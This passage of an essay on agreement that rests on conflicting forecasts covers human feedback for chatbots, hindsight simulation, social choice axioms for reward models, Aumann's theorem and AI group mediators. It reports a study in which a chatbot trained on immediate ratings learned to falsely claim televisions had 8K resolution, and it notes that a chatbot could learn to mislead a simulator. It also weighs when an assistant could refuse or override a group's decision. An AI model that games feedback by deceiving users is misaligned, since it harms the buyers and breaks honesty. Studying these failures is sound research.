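| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The figures are the trained agent's average returns. Raters with the right assumption produced the best agent in three of the four columns. In the 10% column, raters who assumed no random actions produced a better one. When the agent acted randomly more often than its raters assumed, it learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off.

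The researchers then tested whether such beliefs influence real people. They collected data from 259 participants, randomly divided into three groups. One group watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After attention checks and balancing, 46 people remained in each group.

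People who had seen the crash favored the cautious car more than people who had seen the competent driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more cautious average than one from the competent-driving group about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis covered only answers given with extreme confidence.

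Participants were randomly assigned to videos, so the videos must explain the difference, but it is less certain that they did so by changing forecasts. Participants who saw the crash wrote more critical comments about the car's skills, according to ratings by GPT-4. But a crash could also make people care more about safety, which would be a change in values. The study also differs from the case of Alice and Bob. Its raters presumably all wanted to avoid accidents and voted differently because their forecasts differed, whereas Alice and Bob have conflicting values and vote the same way because their forecasts differ.

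Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they asked the same people to rate the same conversation before and after learning how things turned out. Each participant had to buy a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from a chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product.

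Half of the 200 participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

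True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart. Afterward, ratings of the first chatbot fell by more than a point, although it had said nothing new. People's first ratings must therefore have included an expectation about the product, which the result replaced in their second ratings.

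Training on expectations also rewards a chatbot for inflating them. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues trained a small language model on immediate feedback from a larger model that played the customer. Satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The smaller model learned, for instance, to falsely claim that televisions had 8K resolution.

The same incentive could make the case of Alice and Bob worse. A chatbot gets both votes whenever Alice thinks an answer will persuade and Bob thinks it will repel, so training could favor answers that encourage both expectations. The shopping study gave each buyer a requirement but never set one buyer's aims against another's, so it didn't test this effect.

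### What hindsight simulation does to the example

The second chatbot in the table was trained with a method called hindsight simulation. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user does and what results, and the evaluator sees this before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues define a conversation's foresight value as the user's expected utility under the user's own forecast, and its hindsight value as the user's expected utility, with the same preferences, under the simulator's forecast. The method therefore keeps each rater's utilities but replaces all the raters' forecasts with a single forecast, the simulator's.

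Showing Alice and Bob the simulated outcome removes their agreement. If the simulator shows that the blunt answer persuaded readers, Alice votes for that answer, which is now worth 1 to her, and Bob votes for the hedged one. If the simulator shows readers recoiling, Alice and Bob swap votes. Each answer gets one vote in both cases, so the gap is 0 whatever probability the simulator assigns to persuasion. Their average rating of the blunt answer was 0.6 before they saw a result and is 0 afterward.

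The simulator's forecast starts to matter when the two sides are unequal. Suppose 70 raters in 100 share Alice's aim and 30 share Bob's. If the simulator shows persuasion 80% of the time, the blunt answer wins 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 votes on average. If it shows persuasion 20% of the time, the blunt answer wins 38. The developers' choice of simulator then decides which answer the chatbot learns to give, although no rater has agreed with its forecast. Mongin objects to observers who take only utilities from the members and supply their own forecast. That objection applies here too, because the raters' forecasts may reflect evidence that the simulator lacks.

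Votes on single results also lose information about how much people care. The traditionalists should want the bridge only if the chance of transformation is below one in six. Suppose a simulator puts that chance at 40% and shows them one result at a time. If they always vote for the option whose result they like better, they vote for the bridge 60% of the time, although its expected value to them is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 2 = −2.8 under the simulator's forecast. Numerical ratings of the results would avoid this error, as would raters who vote for their preferred result more reliably when more is at stake.

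Hindsight simulation protected shoppers partly because the simulator did not have to rely on the chatbot's claims. Whether a television has 8K resolution doesn't depend on what a chatbot says about it, so developers can have the simulator work out the facts without seeing the conversation. Political answers wouldn't have that protection because their whole effect comes from how readers respond to the words. The simulator would have to read the answer to predict the response, and a chatbot could learn to write text that misleads the simulator instead of the raters.

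The shopping experiments suggest that a simulator can be useful without being very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced a much larger simulator with the small chatbot's underlying model, true utility after training was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But checking a product against a list of features is much easier than predicting how the public will react to an argument.

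### Unanimity as a requirement on reward models

Some researchers judge reward models by the standards of social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. One standard is the Pareto principle, which they call Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies it to rankings of answers and describes it as a basic requirement that every standard voting method meets.

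The usual way of fitting scores comes from a tradition in which people see a common truth imperfectly and their votes help to recover it. Ge and colleagues bring in social choice theory because, they argue, raters can legitimately differ in their values and priorities, so there may be no common truth to find. Alice and Bob fit neither description exactly, because they have different values but also disagree about how readers react, and at least one of them is badly wrong about that.

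Ge and colleagues proved that common training methods can violate unanimity when the reward is linear (a weighted sum of an answer's features). In an invented example based on their construction, two-thirds of the raters like detail and politeness equally, while the other third dislike detail and don't care about politeness.

| Answer | Detail | Politeness | Value to the majority | Value to the minority |
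|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0.998 | 1.003 | 2.001 | −0.998 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the Bradley-Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.35 and politeness about 0.18, so D scores slightly below C. Raters disagree on the other five of the six pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. The fitted scores for C and D are nearly equal, so ranking them in the wrong order worsens the fit very little.

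Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids such failures by considering only rankings that agree with every unanimous preference. It then fills the places from the top, favoring answers that win the most majority contests. More flexible reward models can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove this for rewards built from polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer. In an idealized setting, a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction.

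Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and honesty as the voters, partly because large groups of people seldom agree on a comparison. If one AI model judges every answer by each principle in turn, the votes should all rest on the same forecast. If different models or people did the judging, the votes could again rest on opposite forecasts.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, make unanimity a hard constraint. They add a correction to each answer's linear score, using the smallest total correction that makes every unanimous winner beat the loser of its pair by a fixed margin. The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so developers must score new answers with the linear part alone, which can still violate unanimity. On a real dataset, a version designed for this purpose produced 16.12% fewer violations of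 unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear fit.

All three definitions of unanimity depend only on the raters' votes or rankings, not on their forecasts. Any method that meets them must score the blunt answer above the hedged one, and the corrections by Nasipuri and colleagues would guarantee a minimum gap between the two scores. A reward model that better satisfies unanimity reflects both genuine and spurious agreements more faithfully.

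To restrict the requirement, a developer would have to remove the votes on suspect pairs, or reduce their weight, before fitting anything. Deleting those pairs from the list of unanimous preferences wouldn't be enough. The program by Nasipuri and colleagues also enforces majority preferences where they don't conflict with one another, and any unanimous preference is also a majority preference. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model satisfies unanimity without an added constraint when nothing limits the scores it can assign.

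Some researchers tell annotators to disregard reasons when judging agreement. *VAL-Bench* (2025), which tests whether language models express consistent values, had professional annotators judge whether two responses agreed. Under its guidelines, two people who think something is wrong for different reasons agree on the core position. This rule makes sense for comparing the positions that responses take. If a developer used it to decide which preferences to train on, Alice and Bob would count as agreeing.

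### Votes with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often rate answers without having a stable opinion about them, which is a more basic defect than a conflicting forecast. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a reactor's safety systems.

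The researchers measured how often each person gave conflicting ratings to similar prompts. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That figure measures how much the verdicts depend on which raters the developer keeps, not the share of ratings that are meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

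Alice and Bob don't have this problem. Each has a firm aim and a firm forecast, so each would still choose the blunt answer if the item were repeated next month, reworded, or shown with the two answers in the opposite order. Ghafouri and colleagues propose these three checks. A filter based on these checks would keep both votes and class them among the best data, since the researchers recommend using genuine preferences as a training signal.

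The two problems also call for different corrections. Asking again will show when a rater has no opinion, and the developer loses nothing by dropping that vote, but it will only confirm a settled preference that depends on a forecast. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar blind spot in their own checks. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive are both consistent, although they are answering different questions. The researchers suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. Such interviews could also reveal what raters expect an answer to do.

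### Which remedies would catch the example

A developer who wants to find such votes can ask raters for more information, ask them about something else, or ask them later. The table shows how Alice and Bob would respond in each case.

| Method | Alice | Bob | Forecast that the method relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the answers | Blunt | Blunt | Each rater's own, unseen |
| Vote and give a reason | Blunt, because it will persuade | Blunt, because it will repel | Each rater's own, now visible |
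| Rate the possible results | Persuasion 1, recoil −1 | Persuasion −1, recoil 1 | The developer's, added later |
| Vote after real readers were persuaded | Blunt | Hedged | None for the results observed |
| Vote after a simulated recoil | Hedged | Blunt | The simulator's |

Asking raters for reasons is the smallest change to current practice. Dandekar and colleagues required a reason and a confidence level for each of the 15 comparisons in their driving study, so raters can apparently do this in a short survey. Given both Alice's and Bob's reasons, a person or a language model could quickly spot the conflict. But raters might write only that the blunt answer is clearer, which is compatible with either forecast, and Bob has an incentive not to mention that he hopes it will backfire. Asking raters directly how they expect readers to react would make evasion harder. The standard reward model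 also doesn't use reasons, so the developer would still have to decide what to do with the vote.

Rating results instead of answers exposes the conflict even if neither rater reveals a forecast. Alice and Bob would give opposite scores to persuasion and to recoil, so each result would average 0. The developer scores the blunt answer by multiplying each result's average by its probability and adding the products. With equal numbers on both sides, the score is 0 whatever the probabilities are. If 70 raters share Alice's aim and 30 share Bob's, persuasion averages 0.4 and recoil −0.4. The blunt answer then scores 0.24 if the chance of persuasion is 80% and −0.24 if it is 20%, so the developer needs a defensible forecast.

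Rating only results also leaves out part of what people care about. A rater may object to an answer because it is false or manipulative, even if its readers end up with the right opinion. Raters can't record that objection if they rate only the readers' final views. Developers could ask for separate honesty ratings, but they would have to make sure that raters didn't use them to express a forecast again.

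When raters judge an answer after real events, there is no dispute about whose forecast to use for the events that have already happened. This works best when results arrive quickly and clearly, as with a purchase. Liang and colleagues chose to simulate consequences because exposing people to real ones to get their feedback is practically and ethically difficult. Those difficulties would be greater for political answers, since a developer would have to publish the blunt answer to learn its effect. Raters would also need to see how a large sample of readers responded, because one reader's reaction is weak evidence about the next reader's.

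A developer could combine these methods by first asking raters for their reasons, which takes little effort, and then using simulated or real outcomes only for pairs where the raters' reasons conflict or don't mention effects. In the case of Alice and Bob, the vote for the blunt answer would change from two to none to one each. The reward model would then favor neither the blunt answer nor the hedged one, and the chatbot would still have to answer the question about the tax.

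## Asking the group before acting

An assistant that serves a group can consult its members before carrying out their request, whereas a reward model learns from Alice's and Bob's votes after both raters have left. The assistant can tell the members that they expect different outcomes, let them exchange evidence, and then ask whether they still want the plan.

### The second round

In the bridge case, telling the camps each other's forecasts can change only the traditionalists' vote. They stop wanting the bridge once they put the chance of transformation above one in six, which is just 16% of the way from their original forecast of 5% to the modernizers' 80%.

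The members should exchange findings as well as forecasts. When Alice and Bob both wanted the wrong kit for the printer, hearing each other's forecast would probably have reassured them, but each needed to hear what the other had ruled out. The traditionalists should also learn what the modernizers hope for. People who want the neighbor's firms to come may overrate the chance that they will, which is a reason to discount their forecast, but they may also invite those firms and so make the forecast more likely to come true.

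*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) includes a prompt for language models that forecast in groups of three. Each model receives the other two models' reasoning and probabilities. It is asked to consider what evidence it missed and whether the others' reasoning is convincing, then to give a new forecast with an explanation. The prompt states that the model need not change its forecast. An assistant could send group members much the same text, and should keep that last instruction, because members who feel pressured to agree may produce another agreement that hides their reasons.

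### What Aumann proved

Aumann's theorem gives a reason to expect the second round to work. If two people start from the same probabilities and reason correctly, their forecasts must be equal when those forecasts are common knowledge, even if the two have learned different things. Common knowledge means that each knows both forecasts, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the set of situations that Alice and Bob commonly know to contain the true one. Alice's information sorts these situations into groups, and her forecast is the same in every group because it is common knowledge. If it is 50% in each group, the event has a 50% probability across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Bob's forecast. Since they started from the same probabilities, the event has only one probability across that set, so their forecasts match.

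Reaching common knowledge takes more than one exchange. Suppose someone draws a card at random from four cards numbered 1 to 4. Alice learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half, Bob learns only whether it is 4, and each knows what kind of information the other has. Each forecasts the chance that the number is 1 or 4. The card is a 1, so Alice knows it is 1 or 2 and says one-half, while Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3 and says one-third.

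Neither learns anything from the other's first answer. Alice would have said 50% whichever half the card was in, and Bob's answer rules out only the 4, which she had already ruled out. If an assistant stopped here, it would record a disagreement between two people who know each other's forecasts. If it asks again, Alice repeats 50%, and Bob can now rule out the 3. Had the card been a 3, she would have learned that from his first answer and dropped to 0%. Bob therefore moves to 50% too.

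The economist Herakles Polemarchakis showed that two people's forecasts can follow any path on the way to agreement. They may move apart for several rounds before they converge, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show whether such an exchange is working.

A related theorem shows that people who reason correctly from the same starting probabilities cannot have common knowledge that each expects to gain from betting against the other. If Alice and Bob have talked everything through and both still want the cake bet, they must have started from different probabilities. Comparing forecasts further would not end that disagreement, but looking at the cake would. Critch and Russell call this a "persistent disagreement" and note that their own theorem needs only a disagreement of this kind, which the agent cannot mediate. Their account of a Pareto-optimal agent therefore takes the second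 round for granted.

Real groups often don't meet Aumann's conditions. Few people would draw Bob's inference from a repeated answer. Members may start from different probabilities, as Critch argued, or mean different things by "transformation". The modernizers also have a reason to misstate their forecast. If members start from close but not identical probabilities, their final forecasts will also be close, but nothing ensures that two political camps start that close.

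### How much communication agreement takes

Even ideal reasoners may need to exchange a lot of information. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studied groups of people and AI systems that begin with different forecasts and exchange messages until they nearly agree. For N members, M questions and a permitted gap of ε between any two members' answers, he proved that some problems require a number of bits at least proportional to

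M × N² × log(1/ε),

whatever method the group uses. Going from two members to ten multiplies this minimum by 25, and asking five questions instead of one multiplies it by five. Precision is cheaper, since halving the permitted gap adds only a fixed amount for each question and group size.

Nayebi also proved that agreement is possible. Ideal reasoners need at most a number of messages proportional to

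M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where D is the number of states the world could be in and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The same limit holds if they send only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact figures, so an assistant could poll people in words. The second term grows very fast with the size of the group, because doubling N multiplies it by 128.

The proof relies on the members talking until some shared starting forecast would fit what all of them now think, and then all reasoning from it. People might refuse to take the last step, since a traditionalist who can see that such a forecast exists has no obligation to adopt it.

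For reasoners with limited computing power, the guarantee becomes useless in practice. Nayebi considers two agents who share a starting forecast and have one question to settle. Their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, need only come within one-half of each other, and the method may fail half the time. His formula still gives about 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps. That figure is an upper limit for one method, which requires the agents to be hard to distinguish from ideal reasoners. It doesn't show that two colleagues need that long. The lower limit of M × N² × log(1/ε) is better evidence that reaching agreement takes a lot of communication, but it describes the hardest problems and omits the constant needed to convert it into minutes.

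Nayebi advises settling fewer questions and choosing the ones that matter. He also points out that a group may need to agree only on the best action, not on exact figures. The bridge assistant could follow this by asking whether the chance of transformation is above one in six. Disagreement over whether it is 30% or 80% would not affect the traditionalists' vote.

### The bridge with a closing clause

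The members can also rewrite the request without resolving their disagreement. For example, the assistant could offer them a bridge that it will close, at no cost, if transformation begins. The country would then go back to living without a bridge.

| | If transformation begins | If there is only convenience | Expected utility with the clause | Expected utility without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modernizers | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
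| Traditionalists | 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Life without a bridge is worth 0 to both camps, so neither can end up worse off, whichever forecast is right, and both gain if convenience is the only effect. The agreement now passes the no-betting, total-welfare and common-tastes tests, and the test that judges by each member's forecast. It does not bind the observer under the same-rankings and shared-odds tests, because the camps still disagree about how likely the bridge is to stay open. Mongin would have less to object to, since both camps now want the bridge for its convenience.

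The result depends on closing the bridge in time. Suppose the traditionalists lose something even when it closes, because some weavers have already given up. By the modernizers' forecast, the clause is then good for the traditionalists only if that loss is below 0.5, a twentieth of what they would lose from full transformation. So the members need an early sign that anyone can count, such as the number of workshops that close in a year. If the sign is too sensitive, the bridge could close after a bad year for wool, and both camps would lose a convenience they wanted.

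The modernizers would also want to break the agreement just as it takes effect, when the transformation they value at 10 is under way. An agent that controls the bridge could enforce the clause if the modernizers cannot change its instructions on their own.

Negotiators often use contract conditions to get past a disagreement about the future. When the buyer and seller of a firm disagree about its prospects, they may agree that the buyer will pay more later if sales reach a certain level. The seller expects to receive the extra payment, and the buyer expects not to owe it. This condition makes the disagreement an open bet, whereas the closing clause removes the outcome that the two camps disagree about. The two founders could use a condition like the closing clause by requiring their buyer to keep the product going for five years. The founder who expects the buyer to do so anyway would lose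 nothing, but the founder who hopes the buyer will close it would lose her reason for selling.

Critch and Russell's proposal to make implicit bets explicit in contracts resembles the extra payment. But making a bet explicit doesn't improve it. Alice and Bob already know the terms of the cake bet, and it still gives them less in total than an even split. A bet in money leaves the total unchanged, because one side's loss is the other's gain, so explicit bets are easier to defend in a sale than in dividing a cake.

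The members could also bargain away a closing clause. The traditionalists expect to gain only 0.5 from it, so they would drop it if the modernizers offered them a new market hall worth 0.6 to them. By the modernizers' forecast, the traditionalists would be giving up a gain of 8. They would at least make this trade knowing what the modernizers expect.

### What silence is worth

The modernizers would rather have the bridge with the clause than no bridge, but they much prefer the original request. The clause cuts their expected gain from 8.2 to 0.2, so they have reason to want the assistant to stay silent.

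This makes it hard for the assistant to be neutral. If it speaks, the modernizers will probably lose the bridge they want. If it says nothing, the traditionalists may approve a bridge that the assistant has heard will ruin them. Every option affects the balance between the two groups, and staying silent does not keep the assistant out of the dispute, because it will also build the bridge.

The assistant can instead be neutral by following a rule the group sets before any request arises. The group could decide that, for choices above a certain importance, the assistant will tell everyone when a difference in forecasts could change someone's answer. A member who may know more than the others today and less next month has reason to accept this rule. A member who expects always to know more lacks that reason, and the group might learn something from that member's objection.

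A fixed rule of asking about forecasts before every important decision also protects private information. If the assistant asked only when it suspected a conflict, it would reveal the conflict by asking.

The assistant's task is harder when a member shares a forecast in confidence. Suppose a modernizer writes in a private chat that he expects the bridge to finish off the crafts and can't wait. Human mediators commonly meet each side alone and pass on only what that side allows. But mediators don't usually build the bridge afterward, as the assistant would, so their silence does less to bring about the harm. The assistant could ask the modernizer for permission to share his forecast, or invite him to share it himself. If he refuses, it can still protect the traditionalists without repeating what he wrote, by asking every member in private what result would make them want to undo the decision.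 The traditionalists would say the old way of life beginning to break up, and the assistant could draft the closing clause from their answer alone.

One experiment gives reason for caution about passing on a confidence without naming its source. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes 24 groups of four Korean participants, each with three seniors and one junior, who made decisions for a company. In some groups, an AI system posted its own arguments against the emerging majority view, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In others, it also paraphrased private messages from the junior and posted them as its own. Juniors in those groups participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted the messages because they came from a machine, so the juniors saw the group ignore their views. The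 groups were discussing opinions, not forecasts, but people would probably discount an unattributed forecast in the same way. They also couldn't ask its source about the evidence behind it. In a group of two, anonymity is impossible.

Whatever the rule, members must be able to rely on it. Because models leak more information as conversations go on, Yang and colleagues recommend checks outside the model that control who can see each piece of information, along with a record of where it came from. These would protect members better than a promise in the model's instructions. If members stop trusting the assistant with their real forecasts, it will have no real forecasts to disclose.

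### AI systems that already mediate

The best-studied AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The members then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

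*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), which reports the original experiments with 5,734 participants, found that people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and often moved toward a shared position afterward. The preference was modest, with participants choosing the AI statement 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The same summary reports that disagreement fell in groups with AI mediation but not in groups that talked without it.

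This shows that an AI system can collect views from a group, return a common text and leave people closer together, but not that it brings them closer to the truth, since questions like the voting age have no answer to check against. The system also searches for wording that people will endorse, which is a poor goal when their agreement rests on conflicting forecasts. "The country should have a bridge" would please both camps. Any statement that mentioned the end of the old way of life would lose votes from one camp, so the system would tend to leave out the fact that the traditionalists most need.

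Critics have objected to the goal of consensus on other grounds. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never held that deliberation should be steered toward consensus. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects to the machine's voting rule, which can override a minority to satisfy a slight majority, and calls for a rule that guarantees minorities some influence. Tessler and colleagues write that in the experiments the machine at first represented minorities in proportion to their numbers, but gave them too much weight after the round of criticism. A mediator could therefore favor the majority or the minority without anyone intending it.

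Evidence on shared forecasting is thinner. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) compared teams that made sports forecasts with and without AI agents in the conversation. Teams with agents were more accurate than the betting odds implied (p = 0.002), but their advantage over teams without agents was only borderline significant (p = 0.050). More than 80% of participants thought the agents had helped their group forecast better, which is more confidence than the comparison between teams supports. The participants also all wanted an accurate forecast, whereas the modernizers would be happy to see the traditionalists get theirs wrong.

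### When asking becomes steering

An assistant that explains one camp's forecast to the other comes close to arguing for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI can be in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, raised it by 8.3. In a test with real money, an AI system also raised more for charity than professional fundraisers did.

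The traditionalists would turn against the bridge if their forecast rose by less than 12 points. The comparison with the study is loose, because the researchers measured support for policies, not probabilities, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade. The effect had also dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But a group would vote again within days of hearing from the assistant, when most of the effect might remain.

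Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI systems' advantage over human debaters to how much material the systems could deliver. The systems averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

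To inform members without steering them, an assistant should therefore keep its message short, give each camp's case similar space, and forward members' evidence in their own words. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that several families of language models add a consistent slant when they draft or improve texts on contested topics, and that social networks can amplify it. In one audit, an X feature that uses the Grok model to explain posts leaned toward the pro-life side on abortion, and the researchers traced this to one part of X's instructions to the model. A paraphrase of the traditionalists' case could pick up a slant in the same way, even if no one in the group chose it.

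In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they believed was an AI than from one they believed was a person, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group. A single assistant in a team would therefore meet more resistance than several agents that each speak for their own members.

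### When the question costs too much

The value of asking depends on whose forecast one uses. Suppose the exchange would reveal for certain whether transformation is coming. By the traditionalists' forecast, it has a 5% chance of saving them from a loss of 10, so it is worth 0.5 to them. By the modernizers' forecast, it would be worth 8. The people whom asking protects see the least need for it, so an assistant should not skip the question merely because they are impatient.

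For small decisions, asking the group takes more time than it is worth. Suppose ten colleagues ask the assistant to book the restaurant on the corner, some because they think it is quiet and others because they think it is lively. If the question takes each person five minutes, the group loses 50 minutes of work to prevent one disappointing lunch.

Asking the group can also take too long. If the offer for the two founders' firm expires at midnight and one of them is on a plane, they could lose the sale while they carefully exchange evidence. The assistant could first ask the buyer for another day, or look for a step that it can reverse. It should also have asked the founders earlier what they expected of the buyer, because their expectations were relevant from the first meeting.

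Large groups are the hardest case. Yang and colleagues found that assistants needed more turns to schedule meetings for larger groups, and the same probably applies to collecting forecasts. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has reduced the mediator's work but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. If a question takes 15 minutes, as it did with the Habermas Machine, 100,000 citizens would spend 25,000 hours answering one about the bridge. The assistant could shorten everyone's reading by summarizing, but then its choice of what to include would influence the vote more. It could also question a random sample of a few hundred people, which would reveal the conflict in a small fraction of the time. Everyone outside the sample would still be voting on the forecast they started with, unless the assistant told them what it had learned from the sample.

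## Carrying out or overriding the request once the conflict is known

Suppose the assistant has asked, and both camps have heard each other's forecasts, evidence and hopes. The traditionalists still put the chance of transformation at 5%, the modernizers still put it at 80%, and everyone still wants the original bridge, without a closing clause. Asking again would produce the same answers. The assistant has to decide whether to build the bridge, and it needs a reason either way.

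### Preferring and deciding

Mongin directed his argument at the Pareto principle, which concerns what is better for a group. He distinguished it from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. Suppose voters unanimously elect X as president, but some prefer W or Z and vote for X strategically, and a few may even rank X last. The Pareto principle doesn't apply, because the voters don't all prefer X, but X is still the legitimate president. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity probably creates a problem for democratic sovereignty too, though not one serious enough to call that idea into question.

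The difference matters for an AI system because it may be acting as a planner for the group or as a builder taking the group's instructions. As a planner, it must work out what is best for the poor country, and it can't use the agreement as evidence because the reasons behind it conflict. As a builder, it needs to know whether the people entitled to decide have decided, and they have. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, imagines citizens who all want their state to leave a larger union, some because they expect independence to open it to the world and others because they expect independence to isolate it. He uses the case to show how such agreement loses its force as a guide to what the group should prefer. But if those citizens voted to leave, an official responsible for carrying out the result could not cancel it because their reasons conflicted.

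This defense of obedience requires an actual decision. An agent that has inferred that both founders would like to sell their firm has evidence of their preferences but no instruction to sell. Critch's agent is in a similar position when it settles a bet that neither principal has discussed, unless they agreed to its whole policy beforehand. A reward model never receives a decision, since a rater who picks the blunt answer has not told anyone to publish it. The defense is much stronger for the bridge builder, because both camps have heard the objection and repeated the order.

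Even when the request is legitimate, the assistant has some room to refuse. A president's lawful election obliges the civil service to cooperate, but it doesn't oblige every printer to produce the president's posters. An assistant that the camps could easily replace is like the printer. If it runs the only construction company in the country, it is more like the civil service, and refusing takes the decision away from the people who made it.

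### Agreement without shared reasons

Groups often act together without agreeing on why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these "incompletely theorized agreements" in a 1995 article of that name. For example, people can agree to protect endangered species although some care about nature for its own sake and others hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can pass a law without first settling a philosophical dispute, and respect one another while still disagreeing.

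Some philosophers of public justification, including Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, defend a related position called convergence. On this view, a law is justified to the people living under it if each has sufficient reason to accept it, even if their reasons differ. Their opponents want reasons that everyone can share. Mongin's argument is closer to the opponents' position, because his observer can endorse a preference only by adopting the reasons for it.

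In the endangered species case, supporters have different values but can all be right, because the law can protect nature and also save a plant that produces a medicine. Mongin's cynics and sentimentalists conflict more sharply, since each group dislikes what the other wants, but both know exactly what they will get. An assistant that builds their bridge gives each group a result it has weighed and accepted. Convergence supports carrying out that request, even though Mongin calls the agreement spurious.

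When members agree because of conflicting forecasts, someone's reason for agreeing may turn out to be wrong. If the country is transformed, the traditionalists will have received the opposite of what they voted for. In the cake bet, one person is certain to get the opposite of what they wanted. Sunstein's defense is therefore weaker here, because the members are setting aside a disagreement whose outcome will later leave one of them worse off.

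Convergence can still justify carrying out the request, depending on what counts as a sufficient reason. If any sincerely held reason is sufficient, both camps have one. Gaus instead asks what people would accept after a respectable amount of good reasoning. The traditionalists still support the request after hearing the other side, so their support has passed one check of that kind. To apply the standard fully, the assistant would have to judge whether a careful person could forecast 5% on the evidence. The argument for obeying the members would then depend on the same judgment about their beliefs as the argument for overriding them.

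### The right to make a mistake

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, asks when a group may act against its members' unanimous wishes. He assumes that everyone knows everyone else's judgments and that there is nothing left to discuss, as is now the case for the two camps.

In his main example, two partners who share profits equally consider an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen and nothing otherwise. They should invest if the chance of success is above 10%.

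| | First event | Second event | Both | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% | Don't invest |
| Partner 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% | Don't invest |
| Pooled | 50% | 50% | 25% | Invest |

The partners want the same thing and agree on the answer, but for conflicting reasons. If someone pools their forecasts for each event and then multiplies the results, the project looks excellent.

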